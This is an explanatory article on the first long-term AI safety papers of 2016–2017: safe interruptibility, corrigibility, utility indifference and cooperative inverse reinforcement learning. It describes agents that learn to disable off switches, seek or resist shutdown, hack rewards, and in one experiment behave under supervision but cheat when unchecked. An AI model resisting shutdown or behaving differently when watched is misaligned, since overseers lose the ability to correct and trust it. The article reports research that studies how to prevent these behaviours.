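# The first long-term AI safety papers in the main tracks of AI conferences, 2016–2017

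## What counted as long-term AI safety, and what a main-track paper is

Long-term AI safety is research on the risk that future AI systems, far more capable than present ones, will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that people will be unable to correct them. In 2016 and 2017, a handful of papers on this risk passed full peer review at general AI conferences, which matter more in the field than journals do. Two of the best known date from 2016. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong), presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), shows when a learning machine will not learn to avoid interruption. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues), presented at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, since 2018 NeurIPS), describes a game in which a robot has to find out what a person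 wants. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented *The Off-Switch Game* at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and Paul Christiano and colleagues presented *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* at NIPS.

"AI safety" without "long-term" is a much broader term, which also covers problems like a driverless car misreading a road sign. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a narrower name on the grounds that "AI safety" should cover any safety issue, small or large.

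### The concern around 2015

The usual starting point is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in print in February 2008. Steve Omohundro's example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win any while switched off, so a capable enough robot will act to prevent anyone from switching it off. It would also try to acquire computers and energy, since more of these help with almost any goal, and to keep its goal from being changed, since a robot with a different goal would play less chess. Omohundro assumed that advanced systems will behave as if they maximise a utility function, a numerical rating of outcomes, because a system with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and a machine able to rewrite itself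 would remove such a flaw. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, object that people do not obviously maximise anything, so human-level intelligence does not require it. The objection is weaker for machines that engineers build as maximisers, which are mostly what the 2016 and 2017 papers are about.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected these and many other arguments in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He added the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so greater intelligence does not guarantee better goals. In his best-known example, a machine given the task of making paperclips turns the Earth into a factory and blocks interference because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Capping the order at one million does not obviously help, because the machine can never be quite certain of its count and so has a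 reason to keep counting.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, worried about machines that make high-quality decisions in the service of a badly chosen utility function, as in the story of King Midas. He made this argument in a 2014 comment, reprinted by Bostrom's group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, in which he dismissed worries about machine consciousness. On the website Edge, he also blamed AI researchers for treating the utility function as something given from outside that is not their responsibility. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) then explicitly separated short-term from long-term work in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article that *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015. They classed liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy as short-term. Long-term work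 concerned systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and it included value alignment (making a machine's objective match what people want) and *corrigible* systems, which do not resist shutdown or alteration. They did not claim that such machines were likely, but argued that a non-negligible chance was enough to justify a modest investment, as with home insurance.

### Where the work had appeared

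Most of the writing behind these arguments appeared in places that AI researchers did not have to read. Omohundro's paper went to the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks), a small series that began in 2008. Russell and colleagues cited Bostrom's book for the long-term problems, along with technical reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, a paper from the AGI series and another from a workshop on AI and ethics. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the whole literature, and the corrections to its reference list include many personal websites, posts on the forum Less Wrong and AGI proceedings. Those corrections cover only four principal authors, so they are not a full count of where the work appeared.

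Part of the reason was the form of the work. Burden et al. call the output before 2014 largely theoretical, and arguments about machines that do not exist are hard to fit into a short paper with a theorem or an experiment. The Sotala and Yampolskiy survey is an extreme case. At 60 pages it was too long for a journal, so MIRI first published it itself, and a shorter version later appeared in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal. Reputation probably played a part as well. A panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008–09 reported scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines, though its members still wanted more research. Russell and colleagues felt obliged to deny that their agenda was "anti-AI". None of this shows that the big conferences were turning such papers away, since few people may have written one that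 a reviewer could check.

### Main tracks and workshops

A main track is the part of a conference whose papers go through full peer review and appear in the published proceedings. Several specialists score each submission, the authors usually get a chance to reply, and senior reviewers make the final decision, rejecting most submissions. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to the conference, with its own organisers, who tend to review lightly and welcome short papers and unfinished work. Workshop papers often do not appear in the main proceedings.

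Main-track and workshop papers are easy to confuse in a list of publications, because both can carry the conference's name. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology), distinguished them in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016). She described six papers that she thought relevant to long-term safety, two from the main conference and four from workshops. One of the workshop papers was a poster by Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Russell on what can go wrong with very compliant robots. A main-track paper on robot obedience followed at IJCAI the next year, so workshop work can lead to a main-track paper. Official pages confirm the status of the UAI and IJCAI papers. Oxford's record of *Safely interruptible agents* (2016) lists it as peer reviewed, accepted on 6 May 2016 and published on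 pages 557–566 of the proceedings, and the IJCAI page for *The Off-Switch Game* is labelled "Main track".

### The vocabulary the papers share

Nearly all of these papers use the language of reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In a robot that keeps a flat tidy, the *agent* is the program that chooses what the robot does. The *state* is the robot's situation, including its position, its battery level and where everything lies. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to what the agent does. Writing a good one is harder than it looks. Russell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up rather than for a clean floor, so it empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same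 dirt again.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of such a problem. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and usually a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

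$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there.

In an MDP the robot always knows the state, but a real robot may not know whether there is a sock under the bed or a child asleep behind a closed door. A *partially observable* MDP (POMDP) covers this case. The robot assigns a probability to each possible state and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation $o$, so that $p(s \mid o) \propto p(o \mid s)\,p(s)$. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised, the hidden part of the state is the person's reward function.

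The difference between *on-policy* and *off-policy* learning matters most for the interruptibility paper. Suppose the robot makes a random move one time in ten while it learns, and the shortest way to the kitchen runs along the top of the stairs. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and carries on from there. The algorithm Sarsa is on-policy. After each step, with reward $r$ and new state $s'$, it moves its estimate towards

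$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the robot really takes next, random stumbles included. Falls downstairs therefore lower the value of the short route, and the robot learns to go the long way round. Q-learning is off-policy. It moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the value of the best next action whether or not the robot takes it, and so it goes on preferring the short route, falls and all. Now replace the stumbles with a resident who sometimes picks the robot up and carries it off. Orseau and Armstrong's results turn on whether those interventions leak into the learner's estimates.

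In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the robot instead watches the resident tidy up and infers a reward function that would explain her behavior. If she always clears toys off the floor first, she probably cares about keeping toys off the floor. Researchers usually assume that people act optimally apart from random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An observer who makes the usual assumption will wrongly conclude that the person simply likes smoking.

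### An influential paper with no conference

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was also out by June 2016, and many people would name it first if asked where technical AI safety began. In it, six researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. They sorted accidents into five problems according to where the design went wrong, and illustrated them with an office cleaning robot.

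Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects), or it disables its camera so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). A third arises when the objective is right but takes too much time or effort to check often. The robot has to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone without asking the owner every time. The last two come from the learning process. A robot experimenting with mopping should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

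One way to limit a robot's side effects is to penalize the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's current state and its initial state. But the robot would then resist every change, including those that other people make. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, though standing still can do harm if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues suggested these ideas as starting points for research and did not claim to have solved anything. In the same passage, they cited the cooperative game, off-switch and interruptibility work as related approaches.

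Public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* openly left such scenarios out, on the grounds that they were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation, but it expected its five problems to grow in importance as AI became more capable. The paper is a preprint, posted online without conference review. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which re-examines three of the five problems against real cases, calls it a commonly cited taxonomy, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) still cites it.

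### Which paper was first

Calling one of these papers the first requires a rule for which papers count. A workable rule is that the paper appeared in the main track of a general AI conference and its authors linked the work to long-term risk, either in the paper or in their own statements from about the same time.

Each part of the rule excludes a paper that would otherwise count. Without "general", the first paper would be Omohundro's from 2008, which appeared at a conference on AGI. (UAI still counts as general because its specialism, reasoning under uncertainty, has nothing to do with AI risk.) Without the condition on time, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2000, would qualify, since Russell proposed IRL fifteen years later as one approach to the long-term problem. The link to long-term safety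 must also be the authors' own. Krakovna's list from NIPS 2016 includes a main-conference paper on safe exploration by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, but her judgement that it was relevant is not evidence of why they wrote it.

*Concrete Problems* does not count, whatever its motives, because it was not a main-track paper. The paper by Evans and colleagues is harder to classify. AAAI accepted it in autumn 2015, and they presented it in February 2016, four months before UAI. The Future of Life Institute also records a separate talk by Owain Evans at the conference's workshop on AI and ethics. The paper does not discuss superintelligence or loss of control. Its examples are social networks that choose what to show people, and its conclusion is about systems that people could trust with some of their choices. There is a little more evidence of long-term aims outside the paper. The summary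 of the Future of Life Institute grant that funded it, *Inferring Human Values*, includes the question of whether the approach could let an AI learn "the entirety of human values". In the slides for the AAAI talk, Evans and colleagues named a long-term goal, systems that help people with high-stakes decisions in novel circumstances.

That is barely enough to pass, because a good adviser on hard decisions is not quite the same as a powerful machine that nobody can correct. The grant alone would not have been enough, because the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers by its grantees, far more than anyone would call long-term safety papers.

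Which paper was first depends on the rule. If authors' statements outside the paper count, the first is by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman. If the paper itself must address a long-term problem, the first is by Orseau and Armstrong. Their abstract is about a learning agent that disables its own red button, which is the shutdown problem that Russell and colleagues had listed as long-term the year before. Both answers are defensible, and the two papers appeared close together.

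Less well-known papers include a second UAI paper from 2016, mentioned by Krakovna, on agents that learn to predict one another, and *Inverse Reward Design*, which Hadfield-Menell's group published at NIPS in 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a general survey, covers *Inverse Reward Design*, the cooperative game and learning from human preferences under the heading of reward learning.

| Date and venue | Title | Authors | Result in one line |
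|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016, AAAI | *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* | Evans, Stuhlmüller, Goodman | A model that allows for false beliefs and temptation infers preferences much as human judges do |
| June 2016, UAI | *Safely Interruptible Agents* | Orseau, Armstrong | Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and Sarsa becomes so with an easy change |
| June 2016, UAI | *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | Leike, Taylor, Fallenstein | A framework in which several agents can learn to predict each other in any computable game |
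| December 2016, NIPS | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | Finding the best joint behaviour of person and robot reduces to a POMDP, and a person who acts as if alone is a suboptimal teacher |
| August 2017, IJCAI | *The Off-Switch Game* | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | A robot that is uncertain about its objective can have a reason to leave its off switch working |
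| August 2017, IJCAI | *Should Robots be Obedient?* | Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell | With an imperfectly rational person, a robot that infers preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally |
| December 2017, NIPS | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Christiano, Leike, Brown, Martic, Legg, Amodei | Agents can learn tasks from people's choices between pairs of short clips, with no hand-written reward |
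| December 2017, NIPS | *Inverse Reward Design* | Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel, Russell, Dragan | An agent that treats its given reward as mere evidence of the intended one misbehaves less |

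## Proofs that a learning agent can be interrupted safely (UAI 2016)

*Safely interruptible agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, opens with the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so its designers set the reward at 1 for carrying a box and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which earns it nothing. Carrying is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from its rewards will come to prefer sorting. The people who bring the robot in only want to protect it, but they accidentally change its task.

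The same bias could teach a robot to disable its stop button, or to seek interruptions if they increased its reward. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's experience isn't a reliable fix, because the deletion can also bias what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that learns its task as if it would never be interrupted again.

### Earlier attempts: making the agent indifferent

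Armstrong had been working on a related idea for years. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI next to a pile of explosives, with a person ready to detonate them at the first sign of trouble. An AI with goals of its own would normally have a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed changing its utility function so that it gains nothing by doing so. Let $X$ be a chance event that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and not if it comes out as 0. Among the possible worlds that share a history up to $X$, let $E_1$ and $E_0$ be those with each outcome, and let $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ be their average utilities. In the worlds of $E_1$, the new utility function is

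$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

If the AI expects 10 when the explosives stay quiet and 2 when they go off, every explosion world gets a bonus of 8. The AI then expects 10 either way, and until $X$ happens its decisions do not depend on how likely the explosion is. Armstrong warned that a self-improving AI might still undermine the scheme, for example by raising the value it places on defecting in worlds where $X$ never takes place. (The UAI paper's reference list dates this work to a 2015 workshop, but the Future of Humanity Institute's *Publications* page lists it as a technical report from 2010.)

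*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper that Armstrong co-wrote, applied the idea to a shutdown button. The agent has one utility function for when nobody presses the button and another, which rewards shutting down, for when somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the reward for shutting down, $c$. Suppose normal work is worth 10, there is an even chance that the programmers press the button, and the agent can give up 1 to stop them. If it does nothing, it expects $5 + c/2$. If it blocks the button, it gets 9, so it blocks the button whenever $c$ is below 8. If it can instead trick the programmers into pressing the button, it gets $c$, which is better than doing nothing whenever $c$ is above 10. It might then misbehave on purpose to get itself shut down. Setting $c$ at 10, the most that normal work can bring, removes both incentives.

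That is still some way short of what Soares and colleagues sought. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job. They knew of no utility function that met all these conditions, and called the problem wide open.

Changes to an agent's values raise a similar problem. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described an agent that is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths. It can produce either one cake or three deaths, and it expects that if it asks which to value, the answer will be cake. It doesn't ask, because one cake would then be worth 1, while three deaths are worth 1.5 if it stays unsure and gives each death half weight. Armstrong adapted the 2010 construction to make an agent that neither blocks nor encourages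 changes to its values.

### An interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong left the agent's rewards alone and changed its behaviour instead. During an interruption, the agent follows a different policy, so to the learning algorithm it looks as if the agent had decided to act that way. An interruption scheme has three parts, $\langle I, \theta, \pi^{INT} \rangle$. The initiation function $I$ takes the history so far, $h$, and gives a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 if an operator has sent the stop signal or the robot is at the edge of a cliff. The interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ is what the robot does when stopped, such as standing still or backing away. The bound $\theta_t$, also between 0 and 1, limits the chance that an interruption takes effect at step $t$. If the agent's own policy is $\pi$, it acts according to

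$$\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\, \pi^{INT}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(h)\bigr)\, \pi(a \mid h).$$

When the stop signal is on ($I = 1$), the robot obeys it with probability $\theta_t$, so at $\theta_t = 0.9$ it obeys nine times out of ten. This probability starts below 1 because a robot that always stops in some place never finds out what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong required $\theta_t$ to approach 1 in the long run, but the approach can be slow. One of their schedules is $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, where $c'$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c' = 1$, the robot would still ignore about one signal in fourteen after a million steps, though a smaller $c'$ lowers that figure.

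They then had to define what it means for such an agent to learn its task properly. Let the interrupted agent run up to time $t$, and suppose that nobody will interrupt it from then on. Let $V_t^{*}$ be the discounted reward it would collect from there by following the best possible policy, and $V_t^{\pi}$ what it would collect by following its own policy $\pi$. The policy is *asymptotically safely interruptible* if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{INT}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

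$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left( V_t^{*} - V_t^{\pi} \right) = 0$$

with probability 1. (In a weaker version only the average of the gap over time has to vanish.) Interruptions may distort what the agent learns for a time, but the distortion has to fade.

### An agent that learns to stay away

An agent that maximizes its reward with interruptions included can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong showed this with a problem that has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$. The agent starts in $s_1$, where action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it there, while action $a$ gives 1 and moves it to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action $a$ gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which gives 0.

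Without interruptions, the best policy is to take $a$ every time, which is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. Now let $\theta$ be at least 0.5. The same policy is worth less than

$$1 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.75,$$

because the last term generously assumes that no further interruptions happen after the second step. Taking $b$ every time is worth $0.9 / (1 - 0.5) = 1.8$. The agent that maximises its actual reward therefore stays in $s_1$ for good, where nobody interrupts it. Measured against the best policy for a world without interruptions, it is 0.2 short at every step, however long it learns. So the policy that is best given the interruptions is not safely interruptible.

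### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning avoids this problem because it is off-policy. An interruption changes which actions the agent takes, and so which estimates it updates, but each update still uses the estimated value of the best next action. The proof must also show that the agent gets enough experience. Suppose the agent makes a random choice with probability $\varepsilon$, and on its $n$-th visit to a state both $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \theta$ are proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that it isn't interrupted and tries a particular action is then at least proportional to $1/n$. The sum of $1/n$ over all $n$ is infinite, so the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which is enough for its estimates to converge to the correct values.

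Sarsa, being on-policy, counts forced actions too, and ends up valuing a state $s'$ at

$$\theta I(s') \times (\text{value of the forced action}) + \bigl(1 - \theta I(s')\bigr) \times (\text{value of the best action}).$$

This is a correct estimate of what happens to an interrupted agent, so Sarsa learns to avoid $s_2$. Safe-Sarsa fixes this by changing only the next action used in the update, which it draws from the agent's own policy even if an interruption has made the robot do something else. The algorithm then converges to the same values as it would without interruptions.

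### An agent no computer could run

Orseau and Armstrong acknowledged that the guarantees for Q-learning and Sarsa hold only in small, well-behaved environments. They therefore turned to an idealised agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had described in 2011. The agent has a numbered list of all the deterministic environments that a computer program could generate, and it acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen so far. Occasionally it explores at random for a while. No computer could run this agent, but it can learn in a far wider class of environments than Q-learning can.

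With a little more exploration than in the original design, and $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker, averaged sense. The proof shows that if the agent keeps losing reward by acting on a wrong model, it eventually discards that model. Some short sequence of actions would reveal the mistake, and the agent infinitely often explores at random, without interruption, for long enough to try that sequence. Orseau and Armstrong offered the theorem as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

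### What the theorems assume

The results for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa hold for a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never do anything irreversible. They also require bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The theorems all describe behavior in the limit and don't bound how long a bias lasts, so a real warehouse robot could avoid the rain for years and still count as safely interruptible.

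The most restrictive assumption for long-term safety is that the reward function is correct. Orseau and Armstrong stated it at the outset because they were asking how to keep interventions from spoiling a well-specified task. But the usual worry about advanced AI is that the objective is wrong. A safely interruptible robot with a wrong objective goes back to pursuing it as soon as the interruption ends. By design, it learns nothing from people repeatedly stopping it, although that may be the best available evidence that its reward is wrong.

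Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every algorithm can be easily repaired, for example policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. They also asked whether $\theta$ could rise faster. Scheduled interruptions, such as a one-hour shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, may need a different solution, they wrote, because the robot should then prepare for the shutdown without resisting it.

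### Several learners at once

The result does not carry over to several agents that learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, NIPS 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over to brake, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which keeps Adam from slowing down on a snowy day. Bob never interrupted his own car. It learned from Adam's interruptions of the front car, so giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not have helped.

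Agents that keep adapting to one another may never settle on a best policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the original definition. Theirs requires that interruptions not stop the agents from exploring, and that the way an agent updates its estimates after a given step not depend on $\theta$. Agents that observe everyone's actions meet this definition if their update rule ignores interruptions, as Q-learning's does. Agents that see only their own actions do not meet it even in a simple game where two players each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose interruptions push the first player towards 0 and the second towards 1. If the second player currently prefers 1, the first player's choice of 0 earns the reward with probability $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1 - \theta)$, so what the first player learns about its own action depends on how often the second is interrupted.

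El Mhamdi and colleagues repaired this by signalling every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, so that they all discard that step. Orseau and Armstrong had warned against discarding interrupted experience, which is harmful if interruptions depend on where an action leads, since the agent may then conclude that some places don't exist. But in El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, an interruption depends only on the state and action beforehand, and they proved that discarding those steps doesn't distort the agents' picture of the world. They complained that newspapers had called the 2016 work "Google's big red button", since a kill switch is easy to install and the hard part is building an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

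### Which agents leave the off switch alone

The first tests on deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace the table of estimates, came the same year in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid-based test problems on which Orseau also worked. One is a warehouse with an off switch. The shortest way to the goal leads through a corridor where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends. It can disable the interruption first by taking a longer route over a button. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, so it gets the most reward by pressing the button.

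Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which learns on-policy like Sarsa, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a more complex descendant of Q-learning, didn't, as the theory predicts. But Leike and colleagues had to change their code to get this result. When the interruption replaced Rainbow's move left with a move up, Rainbow had to learn from the move up. If it had learned from the move it proposed, the interruption would have looked like part of the environment again.

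Another of their tests shows a drawback of this indifference. On its way to some gold, the agent can drink whisky for a small extra reward, after which most of its moves are random. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update learned to avoid the whisky. The standard version drank it, because off-policy learning finds the best course on the assumption that the agent can follow it, which is false once the agent has drunk the whisky.

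Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether learning is on-policy or off-policy. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that it depends instead on which action the algorithm learns from. They studied a general model in which the action taken may differ from the one the policy chose, whether because of a supervisor, a safety constraint or a damaged motor. Sarsa has two natural versions in this model, both on-policy. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action actually taken. *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the agent's own policy, much as Safe-Sarsa does, and converges to the same values as Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt also tested an evolution strategy, which keeps the policies that earn the most total reward without estimating the value of single actions.

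In another test, the agent chooses whether to do a task for real or in a simulation, and either way it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and makes the agent abort the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there.

| Algorithm | Off switch | Whisky | Simulation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Leaves it alone | Drinks | Chooses the real task, cheats openly, and the supervisor stops it |
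| Virtual Sarsa | Leaves it alone | Drinks | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Disables it | Avoids | Retreats to the simulation, where nobody checks, and cheats there |
| Evolution strategy | Disables it | Avoids | Behaves in the simulation, then cheats on the real task |

In the simulation test, each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt called Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, although they earned less, because they cheat openly, which reveals that the reward function is flawed.

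These experiments partly answer the question about policy search. Methods that keep whichever policy earns the most reward will learn to avoid interruptions, though a modified version might not. Every algorithm passed one of the off-switch and whisky tests and failed the other, because each either takes account of modified actions or ignores them. An agent can pass both only if its designers decide in advance which changes to its actions count as outside interference and which as consequences of its own behaviour. Somebody has to make this distinction correctly for a robot that might damage itself and might also meet a supervisor.

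*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to drones that keep a memory of what they have observed. It examines what happens after training, when a pilot or a collision-avoidance system briefly takes over and then hands back control. During the takeover, the drone's memory fills with the results of manoeuvres it did not choose, and in simulation it was then more likely to collide. The best design, which feeds information about the interruption into the memory, cut collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with the standard one. The 2016 definition doesn't cover this problem with handing back control, because it focuses on what the agent eventually learns. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) uses the word in another sense, for whether a language model still answers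 well after an interruption in the middle of its reasoning.

### Not learning to resist, and having no reason to

All of these results concern agents that don't learn to resist interruption. Soares and colleagues wanted a stronger property, an agent that has no reason to resist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those colleagues, explained the difference in a short wiki entry, *Interruptibility* (2017). He pointed out that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does nothing about a system that foresees a shutdown it has never experienced and works out that it has to keep running to reach its goal. He added that an advanced AI that knew about its own interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it.

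The point about foresight clearly holds for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa, which learn by trial and error. It is less clear for the idealised agent, which plans ahead. That agent's plans leave out interruptions because in its model of the world it always carries out its own decisions. But a real agent is a program on a computer that somebody can unplug. As Leike and colleagues noted, reinforcement learning usually treats the agent and its environment as strictly separate, which fails when the agent runs on a machine that is part of the world. The theorems don't cover a system that understood this, which could predict what pressing the stop button would do to it and perhaps edit its own code.

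In the two-state example, a Q-learner ends up taking $a$ and accepting the interruptions for a reward of less than 1.75, though it could get 1.8 by avoiding them. It therefore has an incentive to avoid them, but its learning rule keeps it from discovering this. Langlois and Everitt recommended keeping agents from learning such things, and wrote of designers who deliberately blind agents to parts of their environment to make them easier to control. That seems sensible for a system whose learning rule people choose and whose reasoning doesn't go beyond that rule, but it is less reassuring for one that can work out the true rewards for itself.

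Later work has mostly dealt with the two properties separately. On the agent's reasons, *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, discusses the 2016 paper alongside three theorems by Thornley. The theorems show that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions often try to cause their shutdown button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. The study also describes Vincent Conitzer's proposal to build an agent whose main goal is to be switched off.

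Practical guidance has moved towards mechanisms that work whatever the agent has learned. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong in support of standard ways for authorised people to stop an agent, and adds that overseers must keep track of any work it has delegated to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with, and advises developers to build those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning. Developers then don't have to trust a learning rule. But Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that it is unwise to build a system that would resist being stopped if it could, since a smarter-than-human system might find a way around limits that look secure to its makers.

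## A game in which a robot learns what a person wants (NIPS 2016)

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the agent's reward function was correct. At NIPS six months later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped that assumption. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the robot's job is to maximise a person's reward without knowing at first what she finds rewarding. Later papers mostly call this an *assistance game*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opened with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. They concluded that it is best not to give the machine a specific purpose, but to design it to find the right one as it goes along.

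### Why watching people is not enough

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. If a robot adopts that function as its own, then after watching her drink coffee every morning, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot always maximise the person's reward and use what it learns about her only to do that better.

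The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person acts as if she were alone. Quickly making a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach somebody else to make one. She would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee and tell it what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate. The robot could also ask about the button with the steam symbol, or make a cup itself and get it wrong. Standard IRL doesn't allow for this kind of teaching, or for the robot's questions and attempts.

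### The definition

A CIRL game is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

As in an MDP, $S$ is the set of states and $\gamma$ is the discount. The human chooses actions from $A^H$ and the robot from $A^R$, and $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability of the next state after both have acted. The set $\Theta$ contains the human's possible preferences, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward if those preferences are $\theta$. $P_0$ is a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$.

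The game begins with a random draw from $P_0$. Both players know this distribution, but only the person sees $\theta$. At each step, both see the state, choose actions, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, because those would reveal $\theta$.

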